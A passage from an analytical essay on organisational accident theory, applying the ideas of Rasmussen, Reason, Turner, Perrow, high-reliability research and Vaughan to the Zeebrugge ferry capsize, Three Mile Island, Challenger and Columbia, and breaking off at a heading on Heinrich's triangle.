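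Rasmussen also held that if an extra safety measure had prevented the immediate cause, another cause would very likely have set off the accident at another time. This is too pessimistic here. With a working light on the bridge, Lewry would probably have noticed the open doors before he left the berth. The Herald would still have been a poorly run ship with an undivided deck, but it would have flooded only if water had got in some other way.

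The light is a good example of the remedy that Rasmussen preferred. He doubted that wider safety margins would last, since people tend to use up the extra room, as they may drive faster in a car with better brakes. He thought it more promising to show people where the limit was and let them practise working near it. The government moved in this direction after the disaster. The transport secretary told Parliament that it had followed up Sheen's recommendations with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of regulations (Hansard, 1990). According to a summary by btw.media, new British rules required indicators on the bridge, controls on how deep a ship sat in the water, and an explicit report, instead of silence, to confirm that the doors were closed.

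### Mapping an accident

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung developed a diagram called the AcciMap to trace decisions across a whole industry. It has six levels, from top to bottom: government policy, regulators and industry associations, local government, company planning, the actions of people and machines during the accident, and the equipment and surroundings. Investigators place each decision or event at the level where it happened and draw arrows to whatever it affected. Rasmussen's example was a lorry that left the road and spilled oil into a drinking water supply. Tracing the arrows back from the ruptured tank led through the driver's choice of road and the transport firm's schedules to road maintenance budgets and national transport policy.

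A similar map of Zeebrugge would have the tide, the ramp and the undivided deck at the bottom. The next level up would show that Stanley was asleep, Sabel left the deck and Lewry increased speed. The company's crewing rules, timetable and refusal to fit indicator lights would come above that. The safety rules that allowed a passenger ship to have an undivided deck and no door indicator would be higher still.

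An AcciMap would show two effects of the managers' decision to put the Herald on the Zeebrugge route as arrows from one box. Their shared cause is easy to miss in a table. The ship sailed with one officer fewer, which made it more likely that nobody would check the doors. It also used a berth where the crew had to lower the bow, which made open doors more dangerous.

AcciMaps have their own weakness because their arrows do not show how much difference each cause made. Rasmussen included the depressed shipping market of the 1980s in another diagram, which covered tanker and ferry accidents in general. The market may well have mattered, but it also affected thousands of ships that did not capsize. Causes at the higher levels of an AcciMap can explain more accidents but reveal less about why this particular one happened.

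### The failed prosecution

Sheen blamed the company as well as the crew. He wrote that "from top to bottom" the company "was infected with the disease of sloppiness", and found that all its managers, from the directors to the junior superintendents, shared responsibility. An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in October 1987. In 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then renamed P&O European Ferries (Dover), with manslaughter, along with seven individuals, including Stanley, Sabel, Lewry and several people senior to them.

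The trial opened in London in 1990 and collapsed that October. Mr Justice Turner had made an important ruling that a company could in principle commit manslaughter, but he directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals. The prosecution then dropped its case against Stanley and Sabel.

English law at the time treated a company as guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its "controlling mind" was personally guilty. Prosecutors could not combine one manager's refusal of the lights, another's pressure on the timetable and a third's vague orders into one serious crime. Lord Justice Bingham had already rejected combining faults in this way in a 1987 case about the inquest. The prosecution also had to show that the risk of sailing with open doors had been obvious, and experienced ferry captains testified that it had not been obvious to them. Rasmussen's theory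 suggests that a whole trade might drift towards the limit of safe operation together, in which case its members could honestly say this.

The acquittals did not overturn Sheen's findings, because an inquiry can find that a company was badly run without deciding whose fault was grave enough for a conviction. But the old rule favoured large companies, in which many people share decisions about safety. An English court first convicted a company of manslaughter in 1994, after four teenagers died on one of the company's canoe trips. The company was a small activity centre operator, and its managing director had run it closely.

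Parliament changed the test with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Prosecutors no longer need to find one guilty director, and a jury can consider how the company as a whole organised its activities. But prosecutors must still prove a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part. That could be difficult if, as with the Herald's indicator lights, the people who dismissed the warnings were not at the top of the company.

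## Three Mile Island, 1979: are some accidents unavoidable?

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water and part of its core melted. People nearby received very little radiation, but the accident was the worst the American nuclear power industry had known. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the event minor if people had not made mistakes. Charles Perrow used the same accident to argue that such accidents are sometimes unavoidable.

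### How the core lost its water

In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. The feedwater pumps stopped at 36 seconds past four o'clock. The reactor's own water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. All of this followed the design. But radioactive material in the fuel still gave off about 6% of the earlier heat, enough to destroy the core if nothing cooled it.

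Three emergency feedwater pumps started at once, but closed valves blocked their pipes and the steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag hid one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes. The commission found that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

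The relief valve did far more harm. It should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. Emergency injection pumps started automatically and poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. Within minutes the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve open.

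They cut the flow because they thought the reactor had too much water. They judged this from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Their training had taught them never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then find it hard to control the pressure. The level had begun to rise within the first minute, at first because pumps were adding water faster than it escaped, and then because the reactor's water was heating up and expanding. About a minute after the operators cut the injection, the water began to boil, and the steam pushed more of it into the tank. The level therefore kept rising while the reactor was running short of water. Several other signs misled them too:

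| What the operators noticed | How they explained it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light indicated that the power holding it open had gone off | The valve had closed | The valve was stuck open |
| The pressuriser level kept rising | The reactor had plenty of water | The water was expanding and then boiling, which pushed it into the tank while more escaped through the valve |
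| The relief valve's drain pipe was hot | It was still cooling after the valve had opened briefly | Steam and water were escaping through it |
| The main coolant pumps shook violently | The pumps might break, so the operators shut them down | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

A backup valve was finally closed at 6:22 a.m. One operator said in one account that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and in another that the crew could think of nothing else to do. Strong injection of cooling water did not resume for almost another hour, and the core was probably not fully under water again until about 10:30. Six months later, the commission could still only estimate the damage. Engineers who eventually opened the reactor found that about half of the core had melted.

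### What was wrong beforehand

Cutting the injection was an active failure, and the commission called such actions the main reason a minor incident became a serious accident. But the commission traced those actions to conditions that had existed for months or years. The operators had received no specific training on the danger of water boiling in the core. Their training met the regulator's standard, and candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average in the licensing exams, so carelessness is a poor explanation for what the crew did.

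The light was a latent condition. Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operating company, added it to the control panel after the relief valve stuck open in 1978, to make that kind of failure visible. But the light showed whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved, so it helped to hide the same kind of failure in 1979.

Poor maintenance had made another warning sign easier to miss. Company rules required operators to close the backup valve if the drain pipe was hotter than 130°F (54°C). A leak had kept the pipe well above this temperature for weeks, and nobody had closed the valve. When the pipe reached 285°F (141°C) during the accident, the shift supervisor, who was used to high readings, dismissed it.

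The control room made diagnosis harder still. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. One shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the company changed nothing.

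The closed feedwater valves are harder to classify. Workers had closed them for a test two days earlier and may have forgotten to reopen them, but the commission could not rule out that an operator closed them by mistake after the accident began. The closure was a latent condition in the first case and an active failure in the second.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. A relay was missing from the valve's control circuit, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) event record. Pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection, as the crew at Three Mile Island would 18 months later. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, and its operators closed the backup valve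 after about 20 minutes.

Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later defended the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He is not a neutral witness, since his own crew had made a similar mistake, but that mistake also makes the comparison valuable. When two crews at different plants misread the same gauge in the same way, the most likely cause is something they shared, such as their training or the design of the reactor.

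At least three people understood the danger. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that damage to the core would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" if Davis-Besse had been at full power. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out the likely mistake in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the misleading water level, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer his report. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC had passed any of this on to the companies that ran the reactors. Babcock & Wilcox had also not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident.

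Even if the supplier had sent a warning, it might have gone astray. At Three Mile Island, technical analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department and then sit unread for months more. The department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants. The commission described the general problem as a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied important safety questions but did not carry them through to a decision.

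### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner had already described this pattern. For *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he studied public inquiries into three disasters, including the 1966 collapse of a coal tip onto a school and houses at Aberfan in Wales. The common causes he found included rigid beliefs within institutions, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and problems that drew attention away from worse ones. He extended the work to more disasters in a 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*.

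His sequence begins with a normal period, in which people share beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions based on those beliefs. During the incubation period that follows, events that contradict the beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misunderstand them. A precipitating event then exposes the mismatch between belief and reality, and the disaster follows. After the rescue, an inquiry helps people revise their beliefs.

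Three Mile Island fits much of this. Regulators and engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which automatic equipment would have to handle because no person could react in time. They assumed that if they could control such a break, they need not worry much about smaller leaks. The large break was what Turner called a decoy, a real problem that obscured a more pressing one. A 1974 government study had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The commission concluded from the study's figures that the industry should have expected an accident like this one within its first 400 reactor-years of operation, a total it had already passed.

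Reason's latent conditions are weaknesses in the system. Turner's account adds the idea of incubation, a growing gap between the system and what people believe about it. An inspector who shared the industry's beliefs might have looked at the misleading light at Three Mile Island and seen an improvement. *Barry Turner*, a comparison of Turner's work with Perrow's, quotes a later passage in which Reason wrote that Turner's emphasis on culture enriched the idea of latent conditions.

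Turner described events in the incubation period as "unnoticed", which is not quite right here. Individuals noticed the problem and explained it well, but their organisations failed to act. Turner partly allowed for this when he argued that powerful groups decide which hazards count officially and that others may see the situation differently. He also thought that the last error before a disaster was relatively unimportant because so much had already gone wrong. At Three Mile Island the last error mattered a great deal, since full injection would have saved the core, although the beliefs behind that error had been developing for years.

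### Perrow's argument

Perrow already had what he called "a primitive theory about complexity and coupling" when he received transcripts about the accident. He wrote a 45-page paper in thirty days and expanded the theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He accepted that most accidents in risky systems begin with a major failure that somebody could have prevented, but argued that a substantial minority come from small failures that interact in ways nobody expected. He called these system accidents, or "normal" accidents, meaning that they follow from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent.

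The theory depends on two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that are unplanned or hard to see. At Three Mile Island, water had probably leaked into an air system that controlled valves on the feedwater purifiers. The valves closed and the pumps stopped, which caused a relief valve in a different system to open. The operators could not see inside the core and had to infer its condition from instruments elsewhere. In a simpler, linear system such as an assembly line, a fault usually affects the next step and people can see where it is.

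Tight coupling means one event follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when two departments book the same room, somebody can move a lecture. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators boiled dry before the operators found the blocked valves, and nobody could switch off the heat still coming from the fuel.

Complexity makes it hard to prepare for every failure because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. Engineers can study what happens when each of 100 components fails on its own, but those components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, but somebody has to identify the dangerous ones. The commission criticised the NRC for not requiring companies to analyse two independent failures. One of its members, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, objected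 that the rule already assumed an initial fault, a loss of power and the failure of one more important component. Even on his reading, the rule did not cover operators switching off a working safety system.

The two properties also make conflicting demands on management. In a complex system, the people closest to a problem need freedom to investigate and try unusual remedies, so control should be decentralised. In a tightly coupled system there is no time for this, and everyone has to carry out a prepared response promptly, which requires central control and drilled obedience. Perrow argued that an organisation cannot do both at once. The operators' training at Three Mile Island had favoured the prepared response, and their first actions were almost automatic. One of their trained habits was to keep the pressuriser from filling, which was the wrong response to a situation they needed time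 to understand.

Perrow argues that adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can fail or interact, and managers may rely on the extra protection to run the system harder. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve was itself a safety device, and the new light and the many alarms were meant to help the operators. But the emergency injection system was also a safety device, and it would have saved the core if left running. The containment building was another, and it held. The accident supports the claim that a safeguard can create new ways to fail, but it does not show that the plant would have been safer with fewer safeguards.

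Perrow concluded that society should give up complex, tightly coupled systems that could kill very large numbers of people and had reasonable alternatives. He put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this group. He wanted to restrict some other technologies, including marine transport, and try to improve the rest.

### Was it really unforeseeable?

Reason drew on Perrow's ideas about complexity and coupling but was more hopeful that people could find latent conditions in time. Which view is right depends partly on whether anyone could have foreseen an accident like Three Mile Island.

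The warnings after Davis-Besse are strong evidence that the accident at Three Mile Island was avoidable. Engineers had described the stuck valve, the misleading water level and the operators' likely mistake, and one clear instruction might have stopped the sequence of events. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was therefore not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, and that ordinary management failures explain it well. The commission called an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable", but only given the poor training, confusing procedures and other faults it had found. Perrow, by contrast, claimed that some accidents would remain impossible to prevent even if such faults were fixed.

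Perrow has a partial defence. Suppliers and regulators receive many memos about possible dangers, and this one looks decisive because the accident later proved it right. He also expected imperfect training and regulation in any real organisation, so he did not treat them as special explanations for an accident. That makes his theory more realistic but harder to test. If bad management is always present, every accident in a complex system can count as normal, including those that better management would have prevented.

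Perrow later narrowed the claim. In another passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, he wrote that the vast majority of disasters have organisational and ultimately sociocultural causes, and that only a few are system accidents.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Todd La Porte and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations that do hazardous work have so few disasters. They studied the American air traffic control system, the power utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. All did complex, dangerous work under time pressure with very few errors, and the researchers called them high-reliability organisations.

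Their most important finding, as Reason summarised it, was that the same people worked under three systems of authority. In routine periods they followed rank and standard procedures. When the work became intense, authority passed to whoever had the relevant skill, and people talked directly to colleagues instead of going through their superiors. If an air traffic controller had too many aircraft on the screen, others would gather behind the chair, watch silently, point to any danger they saw, and drift away when the load eased. In an emergency, everyone took up duties they had rehearsed.

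This responds directly to Perrow's dilemma, since an organisation that can switch between central and local control does not have to choose one permanently, but knowing when to switch is difficult. The emergency system came into force when there were unmistakable signs of a well-defined danger, and the operators at Three Mile Island had no such signs for the first two hours. They were trying to keep the cooling system from overfilling while the core was drying out. Colleagues watching them might have questioned the hot drain pipe, but everyone in the room had learned the same wrong lesson about the pressuriser.

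The Berkeley group also chose successful organisations to study, so its work cannot show how many others had the same habits and still suffered disasters. Air traffic control may also be easier to keep safe than a reactor, because controllers can loosen the coupling by spacing aircraft further apart or keeping them on the ground. Perrow himself described the airline system as one that tends to avoid errors, unlike marine transport, which he thought tends to induce them.

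### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. The arsenal's record seemed to strongly support the high-reliability view. The armed forces had money, discipline, constant training and many layers of protection, and no weapon had exploded by accident or started a war. Sagan reasoned that if Perrow was right, the records should still contain serious near misses.

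He found many, including one from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The intruder was apparently a bear. At Volk Field, an air base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway after a call to Duluth. An alarm meant to protect the forces from attack had nearly sent armed aircraft into the air when the risk of war was already high.

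Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow over the high-reliability researchers. He also found that the organisations often learned poorly from such events, because people had careers and reputations to protect. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident.

The result is less decisive than it seems, because each near miss shows both that some safeguards failed and that another safeguard or a person prevented an accident. The faulty wiring at Volk Field was also an ordinary latent condition, which a proper test of the alarm could have revealed. The incident therefore equally supports Perrow's view that safety systems create surprises and Reason's view that people can find many of the causes in advance.

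### What would count against each theory

Perrow complained that accident investigations look only at systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not. His complaint applies to all of these theories, including his own. To test normal accident theory, researchers would have to rate systems for complexity and coupling before any accident, then see whether those with high ratings had more system accidents. This would be difficult. According to the 1997 edition of Turner's book, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, the two concepts had proved hard to use and were probably not independent.

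The later record of American reactors is some evidence against a strong version of Perrow's theory. Pigford counted 480 reactor-years of commercial operation by the time of the accident. American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, when the earlier rate would have produced about eight. A rate based on one accident is very uncertain, but the plants remained complex and tightly coupled, so better training, control rooms and sharing of information probably made a large difference. A weaker version of the theory, that such accidents are rare but always possible, fits this record, but then the case for abandoning nuclear power would depend on how rare they are.

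If researchers chose organisations for their flexible authority, before knowing their safety records, and then found that they had disasters as often as others of the same kind, that would undermine high-reliability research. Turner's theory would be much weaker if companies without disasters had ignored just as many warnings.

To test Reason's claim that latent conditions can be found before an accident, auditors could inspect many plants and seal their findings for ten years. If the plants with the worst findings had no more accidents than the rest, or if the accidents came from conditions the auditors had missed, latent conditions would be visible only in hindsight. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox correctly predicted one accident, but nobody counted the memos in which engineers were equally worried about accidents that never happened.

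## Challenger, 1986: a disaster without an operator's error

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch from Florida on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Some NASA engineers had objected to the joint's design since 1977. Challenger's crew made no mistake, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, whose mistake turned a minor fault into an accident. The people who assembled the booster had also followed approved procedures.

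### Two rubber rings

Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor, made each booster's motor in four segments, and technicians joined them at the launch site. At each of these "field joints", the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, sealed the gap, and putty protected them from the heat. The second ring was a backup in case the first leaked. At ignition, the pressure inside the motor would push the putty outwards, compressing the air in front of it and forcing the first ring into the gap.

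Thiokol had expected the pressure to close the joint more tightly, but a test in 1977 showed that the metal parts bent away from each other. The gap between them began to widen at ignition and was fully open after 0.6 seconds. If the first ring had not sealed by then, hot gas could blow past and burn it. The same movement could also pull the metal away from the second ring, so the two seals were vulnerable to a common-cause failure.

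Cold made this worse because cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's bench tests in 1985, a ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F (38°C) and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F (24°C). At 50°F (10°C) it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. The Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of Challenger's failed joint was at about 28°F (−2°C). Smoke appeared near the joint less than a second after ignition. A leak was visible at 58 seconds, and the escaping gas then weakened or pierced the external fuel tank. Nobody can shut down a solid rocket once it is burning, so the crew could not have stopped the leak even if they had known about it.

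### Early warnings

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters. After the 1977 test, a Marshall engineer named Leon Ray called it "unacceptable" to leave the joint unchanged and recommended a redesign. In a memo he drafted in 1978, he warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". Thiokol thought the joint opened less than Ray believed, and the two organisations still disagreed at the time of Challenger's last flight.

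On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The designers had not expected gas to reach the O-rings at all, but nobody raised the damage at the review before the next flight. In December 1982, Marshall formally accepted that the secondary O-ring might not work once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived the requirement the following March, less than a week before a launch. Several managers still believed that the secondary O-ring would work in all but rare cases.

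One of the precautions also caused damage. Technicians checked the seals by pumping air between the two rings, and they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch in case the putty was masking a leak. The stronger test blew holes in the putty, and at launch these holes could direct a jet of hot gas at the first ring. Inspectors had found damage in a field joint after only one of the first nine flights but, according to the Rogers Commission's list of damaged joints, after six of the next 15. Thiokol and NASA knew about this effect and kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure each joint passed the test.

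### Normalisation of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. She had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to the schedule. She concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable had changed their idea of what was normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

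It starts with a signal, such as damage that the design does not allow. Engineers analyse the damage and estimate how bad it could get. A formal review then accepts the risk. After that, people compare new damage with the old damage instead of with the original design, so only something worse will count as a signal. Three flights recorded by the Rogers Commission show the cycle repeating:

| Flight | Signal | Analysis | Acceptance | New baseline |
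|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1984 | Gas eroded first rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test | NASA approved the next flight and accepted that erosion might recur | Some erosion is normal |
| January 1985 | Gas got past the first ring in two field joints and heated a second ring | Cold had made this more likely, but the damage fitted earlier experience | Thiokol called it "not desirable but ... acceptable" | Some gas may pass the first ring |
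| April 1985 | A nozzle joint's first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; gas also eroded the second | A weak leak test had missed a bad seal | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row | Flights can continue with a stronger leak test |

The analysis was the weakest step. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked the claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. He argued that a new bridge has no safety factor if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. He also found that the formula for predicting erosion came from fitting a curve to scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve. The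 0.171 inches of erosion in April 1985 was almost twice the supposed maximum.

Vaughan gave two reasons why nobody broke the cycle. The first was production pressure. She thought budgets and launch dates had become so much a part of the work that it seemed natural to keep flying while engineers studied the problem, usually without anyone consciously choosing schedule over safety. For example, NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the seals in April 1984 and received the final response in August 1985. The shuttle flew nine times in between.

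Her second reason was structural secrecy, in which an organisation's divisions, summaries and reporting rules keep people from learning about a danger, even if nobody means to hide it. In February 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis of the rings, but the most senior review received a one-page version that did not mention temperature. The booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so erosion never entered the log that would have brought it to the shuttle programme's manager. In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system while his colleagues were still trying to fix it. When Rogers asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed, which the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, later called an error.

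### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C). In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, the most gas had leaked past the first ring. Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected the damage, said the grease between the rings was as black as coal.

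Marshall's managers were not convinced. Gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger from cold. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, though he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

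Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. Lund testified that the company normally had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove the joint would fail, because no field joint had failed completely before.

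Better use of the flight records would have helped the engineers. The discussion compared the temperatures of flights with damage but left out the flights without any. When the Rogers Commission included these, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 0.3% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage.

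The stronger leak test could have distorted the comparison, since all four cold flights came after its introduction. But even among the 15 flights with that test, the same calculation gives a chance of only about 1%. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made such a comparison, although both had the data.

### Where was the unsafe act?

The Rogers Commission found that the parts met their specifications and that work at the launch site had generally followed established procedures. Managers' decisions had directly weakened the defences: the joint, its leak test and the reviews that should have stopped the flight. The cold was the local trigger. In Reason's model, only the direct path he added in 1993 can represent management decisions that weaken defences without an operator's error.

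The decision to launch resembles an active failure in that its effect followed within hours. But the officials who gave final approval did not know about Thiokol's objections, and those who did know were managers, not operators. Calling the decision the active failure also overstates the importance of one bad meeting, because if the engineers had won the argument, the shuttle would have flown on a warmer day with the same joint.

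### Did the managers gamble?

A simpler explanation is that managers knew the danger and took a chance. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors that the joint could cause "loss of human life". The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

Vaughan's account explains the years of accepted O-ring damage better than the idea that managers were willing to risk a crew for the schedule. NASA had postponed the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, which would be odd for managers with that attitude. The managers also seem to have believed that the second O-ring would seal the joint if the first failed. They had an obvious motive to testify to this afterwards, but documents from before the accident show the same belief.

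Structural secrecy explains the night before the launch less well. Thiokol's managers knew that their engineers objected, and Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, testified that it was his decision not to take the matter to the programme's manager. That secrecy made it easier for him to keep the dispute within Marshall, but he could have reported it.

### What could 24 safe flights prove?

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights sounds persuasive, but the record was too short to show that the shuttle was safe. Suppose that every flight has the same probability *p* of losing the shuttle, and that the flights are independent. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. To find the highest loss rate compatible with this record at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

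(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The true rate could therefore have been as high as about 12%, or roughly one loss in every eight or nine flights.

Feynman reported that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 successes did little to show who was right:

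| Loss rate per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | 0.025% |

A run of 24 safe flights was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', but a loss within 25 flights was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. To support the managers' figure at 95% confidence from the flight record alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

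The calculation assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful here because no earlier launch had been nearly as cold. Even many more warm launches would have been poor evidence about this one. The calculation also counts a flight with burnt O-rings as an ordinary success, although the damage was a reason to expect worse. Feynman preferred to use such near failures and the history of similar rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, 121 had failed, but he thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for mature designs. With two boosters, the risk would be about 4% per flight, and the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38%.

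### Columbia, 2003

NASA redesigned the joint after the disaster, and no booster joint destroyed another shuttle. In Westrum's terms, this was a sound local repair. The loss of Columbia 17 years later showed that NASA had not fixed how it treated warnings.

Columbia was the second shuttle lost, after 87 safe flights in a row. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the original design requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the shuttle. But the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with available pictures, and NASA had come to treat the resulting damage as a maintenance problem.

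In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster. Managers chose not to classify this as an in-flight anomaly and let the deadline for an explanation slip until after Columbia's launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986. It also found that NASA was under pressure to complete a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. It concluded that NASA had not corrected the institutional causes of the Challenger disaster.

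This is good evidence for Vaughan's account, because the same pattern appeared with a different part and mostly different people. The evidence is not fully independent, since Vaughan advised the board and her ideas influenced its report. The shuttle retired in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, a rate of about 1 in 68, much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

### Successful programmes accept anomalies too

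Complex machines rarely behave exactly as designed, and a programme that stopped for every surprise would never fly. Thiokol based its joint on the Titan III rocket's, and engineers found that hot gas had also reached the O-rings in Titan tests. In 1984 an engineer who compared the two rockets noted that more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure.

The shuttle's main engines are an even better example. NASA at first required sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, the programme relaxed this rule and eventually counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. Feynman thought this closely resembled what had happened with the boosters. Yet the engines worked properly on Challenger's last flight, and they never destroyed a shuttle. Anyone who studied only disasters would miss cases like this.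 Hindsight also makes the warnings people accepted before a disaster look more obvious than they were.

Vaughan could accept most of this. In her view, normalisation is an ordinary part of engineering, which is why competent people did not notice that it had become dangerous. But this makes her theory better at explaining a disaster than at predicting one, because normalisation alone does not distinguish the O-rings from the turbine blades.

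How people respond when a prediction fails is a useful sign of danger. Thiokol had calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, but erosion in the nozzle joint passed that limit in April 1985. Some test data supported Mulloy's explanation that the leak test had missed a bad seal. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told him that the result should also have made him doubt the analysis of the field joints. The programme strengthened the leak test on the nozzle joints and kept flying, when it could have suspended flights until engineers had checked the field-joint analysis.

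## Do minor accidents predict major ones?

The burnt O-rings were a warning about the same joint whose failure later destroyed Challenger. Many companies rely on a much broader warning sign, their total number of minor injuries, and assume that when it falls, the risk of a disaster falls too. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931.

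### Heinrich's triangle

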